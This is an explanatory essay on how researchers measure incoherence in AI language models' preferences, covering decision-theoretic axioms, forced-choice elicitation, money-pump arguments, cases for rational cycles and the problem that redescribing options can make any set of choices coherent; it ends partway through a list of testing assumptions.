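# Measuring incoherence in the preferences of AI agents when rationality leaves their values open

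## What does it mean for preferences to be incoherent?

Preferences are incoherent when they break the rules on how preferences must fit together. These rules come from decision theory, the branch of philosophy and economics that studies the reasoning behind choices. For most of its history, decision theorists had human choosers in mind. Researchers now apply the same rules to large language models, the systems behind AI assistants, because people use these models for work that involves value judgments, such as answering ethical questions, helping with peer review, and standing in for survey respondents.

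Suppose a town council has an assistant compare three park designs, two at a time. The assistant picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking fits all three picks, so something is wrong, but nobody can tell which pick was the mistake. Reversing any one of them produces a consistent ranking, but each reversal puts a different design first. Reversing the first pick gives B, C, A; reversing the second gives C, A, B; and reversing the third gives A, B, C.

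Language models produce such patterns. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven models dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. One model, gpt-oss-20b, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. One could argue for or against each verdict alone, but no single ranking yields all three. It is hard to measure this kind of failure when nothing settles which ranking the model should have had.

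### Preferences and the constraints on them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is comparative because it compares one option with another, and subjective because it belongs to an agent, unlike the claim that one option is in fact better. Philosophers disagree about what this evaluation is. Mentalists think it is a state of mind that explains choices, behaviourists think it is just the pattern in an agent's choices, and functionalists identify it by its role in producing behaviour.

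The dispute matters more for machines than for people. Mentalists class machines with plants and institutions, as things that have no states of mind but whose behaviour an observer can still read as choice. Chawla and his co-authors avoid the issue by meaning only that a model behaves as if it had preference orderings. Here, "preference" means a comparative attitude, or a disposition to choose, that ranks one option above another, a definition broad enough for either camp.

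A coherence constraint is a rule about how preferences must fit together, not about which options to prefer. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone has incomplete preferences if they cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, but do not think them equally bad either. Whether an agent can violate completeness depends on which of the two readings of "preference" we use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that completeness holds automatically if preferences are dispositions to choose and the agent has to choose. If preferences are attitudes, an agent can pick one of two options without preferring it.

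Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water. The park assistant violates transitivity because its preferences form a cycle, a chain that returns to its start.

Independence concerns gambles. If an agent prefers A to B, it should also prefer a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise, whatever C is. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

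Stated like that, independence looks harmless, yet the economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s how readily people violate it. In one version of his example a lottery has 100 tickets, and the chooser faces two decisions:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision, gamble | nothing | 2,500 dollars | 2,400 dollars |
| First decision, safe option | 2,400 dollars | 2,400 dollars | 2,400 dollars |
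| Second decision, larger prize | nothing | 2,500 dollars | nothing |
| Second decision, likelier prize | 2,400 dollars | 2,400 dollars | nothing |

Many people choose the safe option in the first decision and the option with the larger prize in the second. This pattern violates independence. Within each decision, the last column is the same for both options, so it should not affect the choice, and without that column the two decisions are identical.

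Someone with Allais's preferences may still have complete and transitive preferences. Whether she counts as incoherent depends on whether coherence requires independence, and many people who accept independence in the abstract see nothing irrational in her choices. Incoherence is therefore always a violation of one or more constraints from a stated set, and a claim that a model is "incoherent" is incomplete unless it specifies the set. Whether rationality requires each of these constraints is a separate dispute.

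### Utility functions, and how little they settle

A utility function assigns numbers to options such that preferred options get higher numbers. A utility representation theorem gives the conditions under which such a function exists. For a finite set of options, a utility function represents an agent's preferences if and only if they are complete and transitive. No utility function can represent a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

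John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a stronger theorem for gambles in the 1940s. They added independence and a fourth axiom, continuity. Continuity requires that if the agent ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if one can represent it as maximising expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The utilities then show the distances between options as well as their order. For example, a traveller might rank Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and be indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 0.75.

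Many utility functions satisfy the axioms, in two senses that are easy to confuse. One is only a difference in scale. Utilities of 1, 4 and 5 describe the traveller's preferences exactly as well as 0, 0.75 and 1, because the gaps between them are in the same proportion.

The theorems show that preferences with the right structure can be written as numbers, but they don't narrow down what an agent should care about, which is the source of the trouble. A second traveller who ranks the cities in the reverse order also has a utility function, and so does a third who puts Bangkok first. Three cities have six possible strict rankings, all of them complete and transitive. Chawla's team used 50 items in each of their tasks, which gives about 3 × 10^64 strict rankings that are also complete and transitive.

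Decision theorists mostly intend their accounts of rationality to leave an agent's values open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory describes the project as a "minimal account of rationality" that leaves aside which desires are appropriate. On many such accounts, rationality is instrumental, meaning it concerns the pursuit of whatever ends the agent has. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, draw the corresponding line for AI systems. They call an agent's values reasonable if they fall within a range acceptable in a pluralistic society, and coherent if the agent's values in one choice fit with its values in others. They think that trust in an autonomous agent requires both. An agent with appalling values can rank every option without a cycle, so it could get a perfect score on a test that measured only coherence.

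### How researchers elicit preferences from a language model

Researchers can't observe a language model's purchases over a year, so they ask it what it prefers. The standard method is the forced choice, a question that makes the agent pick one of two options, with no "neither" or "equal". For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a ten per cent fall in global poverty. They showed a model two at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer with only "A" or "B".

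A single answer is poor evidence of a model's preference, because models generate text partly at random and may lean towards whichever option comes first. Researchers therefore usually ask each question many times, in both orders, and record the win rate, which is the share of these forced choices in which the model picks one option over the other. Suppose a model picks a kayak over a horse in nine of ten trials with the kayak first, and in five of ten with the kayak second. The kayak's win rate is 14 out of 20, or 0.7. Researchers commonly read a win rate above one half as a preference for that option.

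The order in which options are presented can greatly affect which preferences a model appears to have. If a model always picks the first option and the researcher always lists the kayak first, the model will appear to strongly prefer the kayak. If the researcher uses both orders equally often, the kayak's win rate will be exactly 0.5. A model that answers at random could also produce a win rate of 0.5, so the researcher has to keep the results for each order separate to tell the two models apart.

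Mazeika and his co-authors gave each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, where temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. Their 500 outcomes make nearly 125,000 pairs, so they asked about only some of them, using a procedure that picked the most informative pairs to ask about next. Ajayi and colleagues ran ten trials in each order at a temperature of 0, where a model almost always gives its most likely answer. Repeating a question should add little at that setting, so their 20 trials probably reveal little more than whether the two orders agree. Chawla's group asked about all 1,225 pairs of their 50 items, in both orders and four wordings, and gave the items random labels in case a model favoured a particular letter.

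All of these designs are limited because they force a choice and don't allow the answer "I cannot compare these". Every valid answer picks an option, so the data will look complete whether or not the model has a preference.

### Coherence without an answer key

Coherence is agreement among an agent's own answers, whereas accuracy is agreement with a correct answer and so requires an answer key to measure. Chawla and colleagues used the same forced-choice method on questions with an answer key (which of two American cities has more people, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life) and on questions without one (which joke is funnier, whom a car should hit).

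Suppose a model answers that Chicago is bigger than Houston, Houston bigger than Phoenix, and Phoenix bigger than Chicago. The cycle proves that at least one answer is false, and census figures show that it is the third. A model that got every comparison of cities backwards would have zero accuracy, but its answers would contain no cycle because they would form a consistent ranking in reverse order. Coherence therefore does not show that answers are accurate, although fully accurate answers are always coherent. The questions about the jokes and the car have no record like the census to check against, so a cycle there shows only that the answers are inconsistent with each other. Incoherence is not limited to questions of value, since the same team also found significant intransitivity on the factual tasks.

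The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are a failure, even if no single choice in the cycle is wrong, is the money pump. This is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain. Gustafsson (2022) sketches a version in *Money-Pump Arguments*. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays a small sum to trade B for A. It ends with the option it had at the start and less money.

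### Two senses in which values are "not fixed"

Saying that a language model's values are not fixed can mean that rationality leaves them open, which is the sense used here. The axioms permit any ranking of the parks, so no ranking can serve as the standard for judging the assistant's choices. This applies equally to an agent whose values never change.

Inconsistent choices could also mean that the values change, over time or from one conversation to the next. Someone who preferred sweet drinks at ten and bitter ones at forty has not contradicted herself. The concern is greater for language models, because some researchers think a single model can take on many different characters, and which one appears may depend on the conversation.

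The evidence on how much models' preferences change is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed much the same across seven languages, different wordings, and long software-engineering logs placed before the question. This is somewhat reassuring, but a log about plotting software has little bearing on a model's values, and a long argument about ethics might change its preferences more. Chawla and colleagues, by contrast, found that a mixture of several rankings often explained a model's repeated answers better than a single ranking did.

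Change of this sort is a separate problem from the openness of values, but it affects the measurements because a win rate pools answers from many conversations. Suppose the assistant ranks three options A > B > C in a third of its conversations, B > C > A in another third, and C > A > B in the rest. A then beats B in two thirds of the conversations, B beats C in two thirds, and C beats A in two thirds. The pooled answers form a cycle, even though the assistant was coherent in every conversation.

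## What does rationality demand of an agent that may value anything?

Philosophers who agree that rationality doesn't tell an agent what to value disagree about what it does require. Some say only that an agent must take the means it thinks necessary to its ends. Others say its preferences must satisfy the axioms of decision theory, and a few think certain ends are irrational whatever else the agent wants. What a researcher can count as incoherence depends on which of these accounts is right.

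### Taking the means to one's ends

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched isn't going against reason. On the strictest view in this tradition, rationality governs only means. An agent that intends an end, and believes some step is necessary for it, must intend that step too. Suppose an assistant intends to finish a budget report by Friday and believes it must ask the finance department for figures to do so, but doesn't intend to ask. The assistant is incoherent, whether or not the report is worth writing.

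Philosophers now treat this failure as one case of structural irrationality, in which attitudes clash even if each is acceptable alone. They disagree about why the clash is irrational. Errol Lord and Benjamin Kiesewetter think that an agent whose attitudes clash must be going against some decisive reason. Fink (2023), in *The Essence of Structural Irrationality*, offers a counterexample. Someone intends to recover from a deep trauma, intends not to smoke, and believes on good evidence that he can't recover without smoking. Each attitude may be permitted, in which case he goes against no decisive reason, yet he is plainly incoherent. Fink thinks he is incoherent because his attitudes cannot all succeed.

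Alex Worsnip proposes instead that attitudes are incoherent if people are disposed to drop at least one of them on noticing that they hold them all. He adds that the weaker this disposition is, the milder the incoherence. This suggests measuring incoherence by pointing out the clash to an agent and recording how often it changes its mind. But people sometimes knowingly fail to intend what they believe they ought to do, and Fink takes this as evidence that the disposition isn't essential to incoherence.

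A researcher who accepted only the means-end rule would measure incoherence by counting the necessary steps that an agent fails to intend. Forced choices between pairs of options can't provide that count, because it depends on the agent's aims and beliefs. The park assistant's cycle would count as incoherence only if it interfered with something the assistant was trying to do.

Fink classifies cyclic preferences as irrational. If an agent prefers A to B because it judges that A has more of some property, the preference succeeds only if A does have more of it. For every preference in a cycle to succeed, A would need to have more of the property than A itself, which is impossible. The argument works if a single property ranks the options, as height ranks people. Defenders of rational cycles deny that an overall judgment about several qualities has to rank options in this way.

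### Satisfying the axioms

The means-end rule gives no guidance to a traveller who wants a trip to be both cheap and short when the cheap train is slow, because neither train is a necessary means to everything she wants. Decision theory covers such cases and choices with uncertain results, and its axioms mention no particular end. Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, argues that if Hume's followers are right about practical rationality, decision theory must play a very large part in their account. On this view, a researcher can count cycles, gaps in preference and violations of independence, and forced choices provide evidence of at least the cycles.

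It is less clear whether serving one's ends requires obeying the axioms. Thoma argues in *Advice for the Steady* (2017) that the core requirements of orthodox decision theory can't be defended as general requirements of instrumental rationality. In *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them* (2024), she points out that people usually begin deliberating with attitudes to features, such as wanting less pain or more money, and form a preference between whole options near the end. They can make mistakes on the way. Someone could even end up preferring an option that is worse in one respect and better in none, and it would be odd if rationality then required her to choose it.

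Thoma concludes that preferences are fallible summaries of what an agent cares about. If she is right, a model could rank every park without a cycle and still misjudge them by its own standards, for instance by putting a noisy park first when it cares most about quiet. A researcher could detect this only by comparing the model's choices with its attitudes to noise, shade and cost.

Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, questions how far the demand for coherence extends. He describes an experiment in which college students chose between two jobs, one with a salary of $31,500 and 15 days of holiday, the other with $36,500 and 5 days. They later saw the first job again and named the salary that would make a job with 5 days of holiday equally good. Most students chose the job with the higher salary but then named a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred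 the job with the longer holiday. Psychologists have found many such reversals, and some conclude that people construct their preferences in response to the question they are asked.

Kim requires coherence only among the judgments an agent uses within one decision problem, relative to its goals there. He argues that a single set of preferences for every question would have required the students to evaluate complete descriptions of the world, down to the position of every particle. No human can do that, and nobody is obliged to do the impossible. From this limited requirement he builds an account on which agents are rational to varying degrees.

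If coherence is local, we should read some tests of language models differently. In Mazeika's test, a preference cycle could include both a kayak and global poverty. That would be weaker evidence of irrationality than a cycle among three parks that a council is choosing between. Kim's argument is about humans, but language models can't process every detail of the world either.

### Limits on the ends themselves

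In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will mind the pain when it comes. Parfit thinks this pattern of concern is irrational, even though it involves no false belief.

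The axioms don't rule out the man's indifference to pain on future Tuesdays. On Monday he can rank every possible schedule of operations by the pain it causes on days other than Tuesday, and that ranking contains no cycle. A clinic could still profit from him if he didn't think ahead. On Monday he would pay to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he would pay to move it back. He would lose money because his preferences change overnight, so a test of his Monday preferences alone would reveal no incoherence.

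Followers of Hume can say that the man is very strange but not irrational. Anyone who sides with Parfit could add a penalty for irrational ends to a measure of incoherence, for example by deducting points when an agent treats the day of the week as if it mattered in itself. But someone would first have to decide which differences are arbitrary, and so supply part of the answer key that measures of coherence were supposed to do without. The penalty would also blur the distinction that Ajayi and colleagues draw between coherent values and reasonable ones.

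### The money pump, trade by trade

Most tests of coherence look for cycles, so much depends on whether the money pump really shows that cycles are irrational. In Gustafsson's main example, a dean offers an academic three contracts:

- A is a full professorship at $5,000.
- B is an associate professorship at $5,500.
- C is an assistant professorship at $6,000.

The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs him only $500. But he prefers C to A, because moving up from C to A would cost him $1,000. Starting with A, he pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. He now has A again and has lost $60.

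He loses the money because he treats each trade as if it were the last. If he knew all the offers in advance, he could reason backwards. At the third trade he would swap B for A, so accepting the second would leave him with A and $60 poorer. He would rather stop at C, having paid $20, so he would refuse the second trade. He would still accept the first, because he prefers getting C for $20 to keeping A, but the dean could not lead him back to A with less money.

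Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, answered with an exploiter who persists. A pump of this kind works if the dean repeats offers that the academic has refused. But Gustafsson notes that such a scheme relies on a contentious assumption, that the academic would still trust himself to choose rationally after he had already made an irrational choice. He prefers a different scheme, in which the dean asks for the money first. The academic again holds A and knows about all three offers:

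| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 to keep A and end the deal | A, $20 poorer | He gets offer 2 | Accepts, since refusing would lead to B |
| 2. Swap A for B and end the deal | B | He gets offer 3 | Would accept, since refusing would lead to C |
| 3. Swap A for C | C | He keeps A | Would accept, since he prefers C to A |

The table is easiest to follow from the bottom up, starting with the third offer. He would take C there, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and he would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A with $20 less, and he prefers A with $20 less. He pays $20 to keep a contract he could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers. Because the deal ends when he pays, the argument doesn't depend on how he would reason after a mistake.

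Paying looks sensible, given what he expects to do later. Gustafsson agrees, and says that the fault lies in the preferences that put him in this position. His argument assumes, among other things, that:

- it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free;
- someone who prefers one option to another would still prefer it at some small cost;
- only the options still within reach should affect a choice;
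- preferences are irrational if they would force the agent into irrationality in any possible situation, however unlikely.

Because of the last assumption, it doesn't matter whether anyone ever tries to exploit the agent. The argument is meant to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, not to predict that an agent with them will lose money.

The classic money pump argument also doesn't rule out every violation of transitivity, because it applies only to cycles in which every preference is strict (Mongin, 2012, *The Extended Money Pump Argument*). Someone who can't taste one extra lump of sugar in her coffee may be indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, yet prefer three to one. She violates transitivity, but the argument doesn't apply to her because only one of her three preferences is strict.

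Gustafsson extends the argument to her with three gambles whose results depend on which of three events happens:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Gamble Y | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |
| Gamble Z | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |

The step from coffee to gambles uses a dominance principle, which says that an agent should prefer one gamble to another if it is at least as good whatever happens and better in some possible event. X is better than Y for her if event 3 happens, and she is indifferent between them otherwise, so she should prefer X. She should likewise prefer Y to Z and Z to X. These strict preferences form a cycle, which the dean's scheme can exploit.

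### Sticking to a plan

The academic could try to avoid the dean's scheme by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and then keeping to that decision. Philosophers call this resolute choice. It becomes difficult at the third offer, where keeping to his plan means keeping A even though he prefers C.

Gustafsson considers several explanations of how an agent with cyclic preferences might stick to a plan. If the agent acts against his preference, he chooses an option he likes less, all things considered. If adopting the plan changes his preferences so that he now wants A most, he escapes by giving up the cycle, which suggests that the cycle was the problem. If the plan makes him unable to accept later offers, he has an option that the original problem didn't include.

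He might also care about keeping to his plans. At the third offer, he would then be choosing between A with his plan intact and C with his plan broken, and he may prefer the first. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about a past plan for its own sake, but acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal decision theory because it restricts what an agent may want. Anyone who thinks an agent may value anything has a good reason to resist this reply, since valuing keeping to one's plans is much less peculiar than valuing painless Wednesdays. So the best-known argument for the constraint works only with a small limit on values, although the constraint is supposed to leave values open.

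Thoma defends the planner without adding a new value, using a rule from the theory of tournaments. One option beats another if the agent prefers it, and covers another if it beats both that option and everything that option beats. In the dean's scheme, A covers A-minus-$20 because A beats it and also beats B, the only option that A-minus-$20 beats. None of A, B and C covers another. If rationality forbids the academic to end a series of choices with a covered option, he may finish with any of the three contracts but mustn't pay to keep the one he has.

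Gustafsson considers the same rule and finds that it doesn't protect an agent who applies it separately at each choice. In the original three-trade pump, A is no longer available by the last trade, so nothing covers A-minus-a-fee. Thoma applies the rule to the whole series of trades. They therefore disagree about whether an option the agent has already passed up can affect what it should do now. If it can, an agent may be able to keep its cyclic preferences without losing money.

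### Can a cycle be rational?

Some philosophers go further and argue that certain cycles are reasonable responses to the options. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, describes Fred, who is choosing lunch. Pizza costs $2, spaghetti $4 and saltimbocca, a veal dish, $6. Fred enjoys each dish more than the cheaper one before it, and he hardly notices a difference of $2, but he does care about a difference of $4. Baumann gives numbers for the advantage of switching from one dish to another:

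| Switch | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza to spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Spaghetti to saltimbocca | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Every switch is an improvement, so Fred's preferences form a cycle. Taste adds up in the usual way, since two gains of 0.3 equal one loss of 0.6. But two $2 differences in money count for 0.002 in total, while one $4 difference counts for 0.799. Baumann sees no mistake in this. Fred can't do any better, because for every dish there is another he likes more.

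Baumann still accepts transitivity for preferences based on one criterion, and for those based on several if each criterion adds up in the usual way. If someone ranks fruit by taste alone but prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach, and a peach to a banana, Baumann thinks something has gone wrong. A researcher who agreed with him would have to know why a model made its choices before counting a cycle against it. That would be a problem for tests that record only "A" or "B", since choices about parks, jokes and dilemmas with runaway cars usually involve several criteria.

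The academic's preferences have the same form as Fred's, so the same scheme works on Fred. If he is holding the pizza, he would pay a few cents to keep it rather than go through the offers of saltimbocca and then spaghetti. Anyone who calls Fred rational must therefore reject one of Gustafsson's assumptions. If Thoma is right, Fred may have made a mistake even if nobody exploits him, because he cares about taste and money, and his preferences between dishes may summarise those concerns badly. But that criticism needs an account of how he should combine taste and money, which transitivity alone doesn't provide.

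Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental Rationality Revamped*, defends cyclic preferences but agrees that rational agents shouldn't let them lead to disaster. Her main case is Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device that causes pain. Each higher setting pays him more money but adds too little pain for him to notice. He always prefers the next setting up, but he would rather be at the first setting, with no pain and no money, than at the last, rich and in agony. If he follows his preferences one step at a time, he ends up at the last setting.

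Andreou thinks the self-torturer's preferences may be rational and that his mistake would be to act on them at every step. People also judge options as poor, good or great, and on her account a series of choices shouldn't leave an agent in a worse category than it could have reached. No single step takes him from "good" to "terrible", so the requirement has to apply to the whole series. Thoma agrees that he should stop, but thinks the covering rule can explain why with preferences alone, since a setting with little pain and a fair amount of money covers the agonising ones.

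On either view, a test for irrationality should measure where a series of choices ends. A test made of separate forced choices would give the self-torturer the same score whether he stopped at a comfortable setting or went on to the last one.

The remaining arguments for transitivity don't settle the matter. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, discusses Donald Davidson's comparison of preference with length. If "longer than" weren't transitive, it would be hard to say what measuring length meant. The economist Paul Anand replies with a comparison to sport, where a low-ranked team can have just the right players to beat the champions and nobody thinks the results are illogical. The two sides disagree about whether preference is more like length or more like winning a match.

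### The choice of constraints

Suppose one model has cycles in 2 per cent of the triples that a researcher tests and never violates independence. Another has no cycles but makes Allais's choices in 30 per cent of the lottery problems. The first is more incoherent on a list that contains only transitivity, and the second may be more incoherent once independence is on the list. Philosophers dispute most of the constraints that could go on such a list:

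| Constraint | An example of a violation | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Means-end coherence | Not intending a step one believes necessary | Why it is irrational, more than whether it is |
| No cycles | The academic's contracts | Baumann and Andreou think that some cycles are rational |
| Transitivity | The coffee drinker's indifference | Gustafsson's full argument relies on completeness |
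| Completeness | No view on pandas against pyramids | Whether gaps in preference are irrational |
| Independence | Allais's lottery choices | Many people see nothing irrational in them |
| Continuity | Refusing any risk of death for a second candy bar | Gustafsson has only something close to a money pump |
| Limits on ends | Indifference to future Tuesdays | Hume's followers reject all such limits |

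Continuity shows why including every axiom by default would be unwise. Someone may violate it by preferring two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but refusing even the smallest chance of death for the second bar. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, though he grants that his argument against it is weaker, because an exploiter would have to accept a tiny chance of giving something up. Many users would want a model to refuse to accept any risk to a person's life for a trivial convenience, which would also violate continuity.

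Veit argues that no single true theory of rationality will settle whether rationality requires transitivity, and that the answer depends on the purpose of the model that includes it. On that view, a company whose agent trades with strangers has a practical reason to check its preferences for cycles, since strangers may exploit them. A researcher who wants to summarise an AI agent's choices with a utility function needs completeness and transitivity, even if rationality requires neither.

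## Can any choices be made coherent by redescribing the options?

Before counting cycles, a researcher has to decide when an option in one question is the same as an option in another. An agent that picks A over B, B over C and C over A has cyclic preferences only if the C it turned down for B is the same option as the C it picked over A. If the two differ in a way that matters to the agent, it has ranked four options rather than three, and its ranking may be coherent.

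### Maurice's holiday

Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, argues that this defence is available to every agent, whatever it chooses. His example is Maurice, who is deciding how to spend a holiday. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out his choices:

- Between home and Rome, he stays at home.
- Between Rome and mountaineering, he goes to Rome.
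- Between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering.

These preferences form a cycle, but Maurice denies that he is inconsistent. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward. Staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. He therefore splits "home" in two and ranks four options, from best to worst:

1. home after turning down Rome
2. Rome
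3. mountaineering
4. home after refusing the mountains

All three of his choices follow this ranking, and it contains no cycle.

Redescriptions like this are often correct. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and keeps the one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. But when offered both apples, the guest politely takes the small one. A tester who recorded only the names of the fruit would find a cycle and miss the guest's concern for the host.

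### How to remove every cycle

Maurice had a reason for splitting "home", but the method works just as well without one. Take the park assistant, which picks A over B, B over C, and C over A:

1. Describe each park together with the park it was up against. A becomes two options, "A against B" and "A against C". B and C split in the same way, which makes six options.
2. Rewrite the choices. The assistant prefers "A against B" to "B against A", "B against C" to "C against B", and "C against A" to "A against C".
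3. Each of the six options now appears in only one choice, so no chain of preferences can run from one choice to the next.
4. Put the three options that the assistant picked at the top, in any order, and the three it rejected below them. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it agrees with every choice.

These steps work whatever the assistant picked. The 50 items that Chawla and colleagues used would become 2,450 finer options, and every possible set of answers to their 1,225 pairs would fit some ranking. If a model answers the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday, we can add the day to the description.

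If any choices could be made coherent by redescribing the options, transitivity would still be a rule of rationality, but no set of choices could break it, so every agent would get a perfect score for coherence. Mamou calls this the emptiness problem.

### Which differences may matter

Broome's target is the moderate Humean, who thinks that rationality permits any preferences as long as they fit together. He offers two ways to stop the redescriptions:

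- Treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
- Let the agent distinguish outcomes as finely as it likes, but require it to be indifferent between them unless some difference makes a preference rational.

Suppose looking like a coward is not a rational ground for preference. If outcomes count as different only when it would be rational to prefer one to the other, Maurice's two ways of staying at home are the same outcome, and his preferences form a cycle again. If he may distinguish the two but must be indifferent between them, his preferences are still incoherent, because he ranks one above Rome and the other below mountaineering. But if looking like a coward is a rational ground for preference, neither rule counts against him. Broome takes no position on whether Maurice is rational.

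Both rules imply that some preferences are irrational whatever else the agent wants. The moderate Humean can't accept this, so Broome concludes that she must either allow any pattern of choices or stop being a Humean. If he is right, nobody can measure incoherence without setting some limits on an agent's values. The limits could be very modest, such as forbidding an agent to care which park a design was compared with.

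### Replies on the Humean's behalf

In *Rational preference*, Dreier, who says he finds Humeanism very attractive, proposes a test that uses only Maurice's own preferences, so no outsider has to decide whether cowardice is allowed to matter. The test is whether Maurice would rather stay home, having turned down Rome, than go mountaineering. Nobody can offer him this choice, because once mountaineering is on offer, staying home means turning it down. But he can imagine the choice, and if he has the preference, he does care about what he turns down. If he simply hadn't noticed the cycle, or noticed and didn't care, Dreier thinks his preferences are irrational.

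Mamou replies with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers skiing to staying at home and Rome to skiing, but Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. She therefore treats Rome as two different options, depending on whether she could have stayed at home, but treats home as a single option. She may well prefer skiing to staying at home whatever she turned down, so she would fail Dreier's test even though her choices make as much sense as Maurice's. An agent could also pass the test by having the required preference for reasons unrelated to its cyclic choices.

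Dreier could repair the test by asking about every pair of finer options, but Mamou thinks this would be demanding too much of the agent. Three holidays give six finer options and so 15 pairs, of which only three could be real choices. Chawla's 50 items would give about three million pairs. It would be more manageable for a researcher to ask only about the options in a cycle a model had already produced. But the questions would still concern imaginary choices, and the model might give a plausible reason that had played no part in its original answers.

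Mamou defends the Humean differently. Decision theory starts from a description of the choice and assumes that this description includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can't claim that his three-option and four-option descriptions are both complete. He is coherent under only one of them, and decision theory doesn't determine which to use. Mamou leaves that question to a separate theory of how to represent decisions, and grants that this theory might need limits on preferences. This defense may succeed, but it doesn't help a tester, who must choose a description before computing any score.

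Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory might seem to avoid the problem, because its recommendations don't depend on how finely we divide the options. In his theory, the value of staying at home is an average:

value of home = (value of home without looking like a coward × probability of not looking like one) + (value of home while looking like a coward × probability of looking like one)

Suppose home is worth 10 to Maurice if he doesn't look like a coward for staying there and 0 if he does, Rome is worth 7, and mountaineering is worth 4. If he is equally likely to look like a coward or not, home is worth 5, and he should rank it between Rome and mountaineering. But Maurice knows which option he is turning down. He has no chance of looking like a coward if he turns down Rome, so home is worth 10 and he stays. If the alternative is mountaineering, he is certain to look like one, so home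 is worth 0 and he goes. The theory fits all three of his original choices. The theory would count against him only if he had to evaluate "home" apart from the choice he faces, and Mamou doesn't think rationality requires this.

### Utility functions over whole histories

The same method works for behaviour of any kind. Call the complete record of what an agent observes and does its history. Suppose that what the agent has seen and done so far always determines its next action. We can then define a utility function over histories:

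U(history) = 1 if every action in it is the one this agent would take, and 0 otherwise.

The agent maximises this function whatever it does. For example, the academic who paid $60 to get back his own contract maximises a function that ranks that series of trades highest. For an agent that acts at random, we can give every history the same utility, which makes all actions equally good. We can therefore infer nothing about an agent's behaviour from the fact that it maximises some utility function, unless we restrict which functions count. This is consistent with the theorem that no utility function can represent a cycle, because the theorem concerns a fixed set of options, and histories divide those options more finely.

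Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose one such restriction. They study artificial environments in which a reward function gives an agent points for its moves. A function that gave points for every move the agent actually makes would fit any fixed way of behaving. They therefore look at sparse reward functions, which give points in only a few places. They generate some policies (rules for how to act in each state) at random, and others by drawing a sparse reward function at random and finding a policy that does nearly as well as possible on it. A policy's goal-directedness is then:

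G = probability of this policy if it came from a sparse reward function ÷ probability of this policy if it came from a random draw

If both sources are equally likely beforehand, the score G equals p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the policy came from a reward function. A trained classifier estimates p, so a policy with p = 0.8 scores 4. In environments with ten states and four actions, higher-scoring policies tended to stay in place less and pass through states with more onward routes.

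This gives a score without specifying the agent's goal, but it assumes that goals tend to be concentrated in a few places. An agent with many small concerns could get a lower score even if it pursued all of them very well.

### Two identical portfolios

Anyone who tests a language model for coherence has to make similar assumptions about which differences between questions don't matter. Four common ones, from the weakest to the strongest, are:

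1. The position and label of an option don't matter.
2. Its wording doesn't matter, as long as the facts are the same.
3. The model answers every question in the same role.
4. More of a good feature is better.

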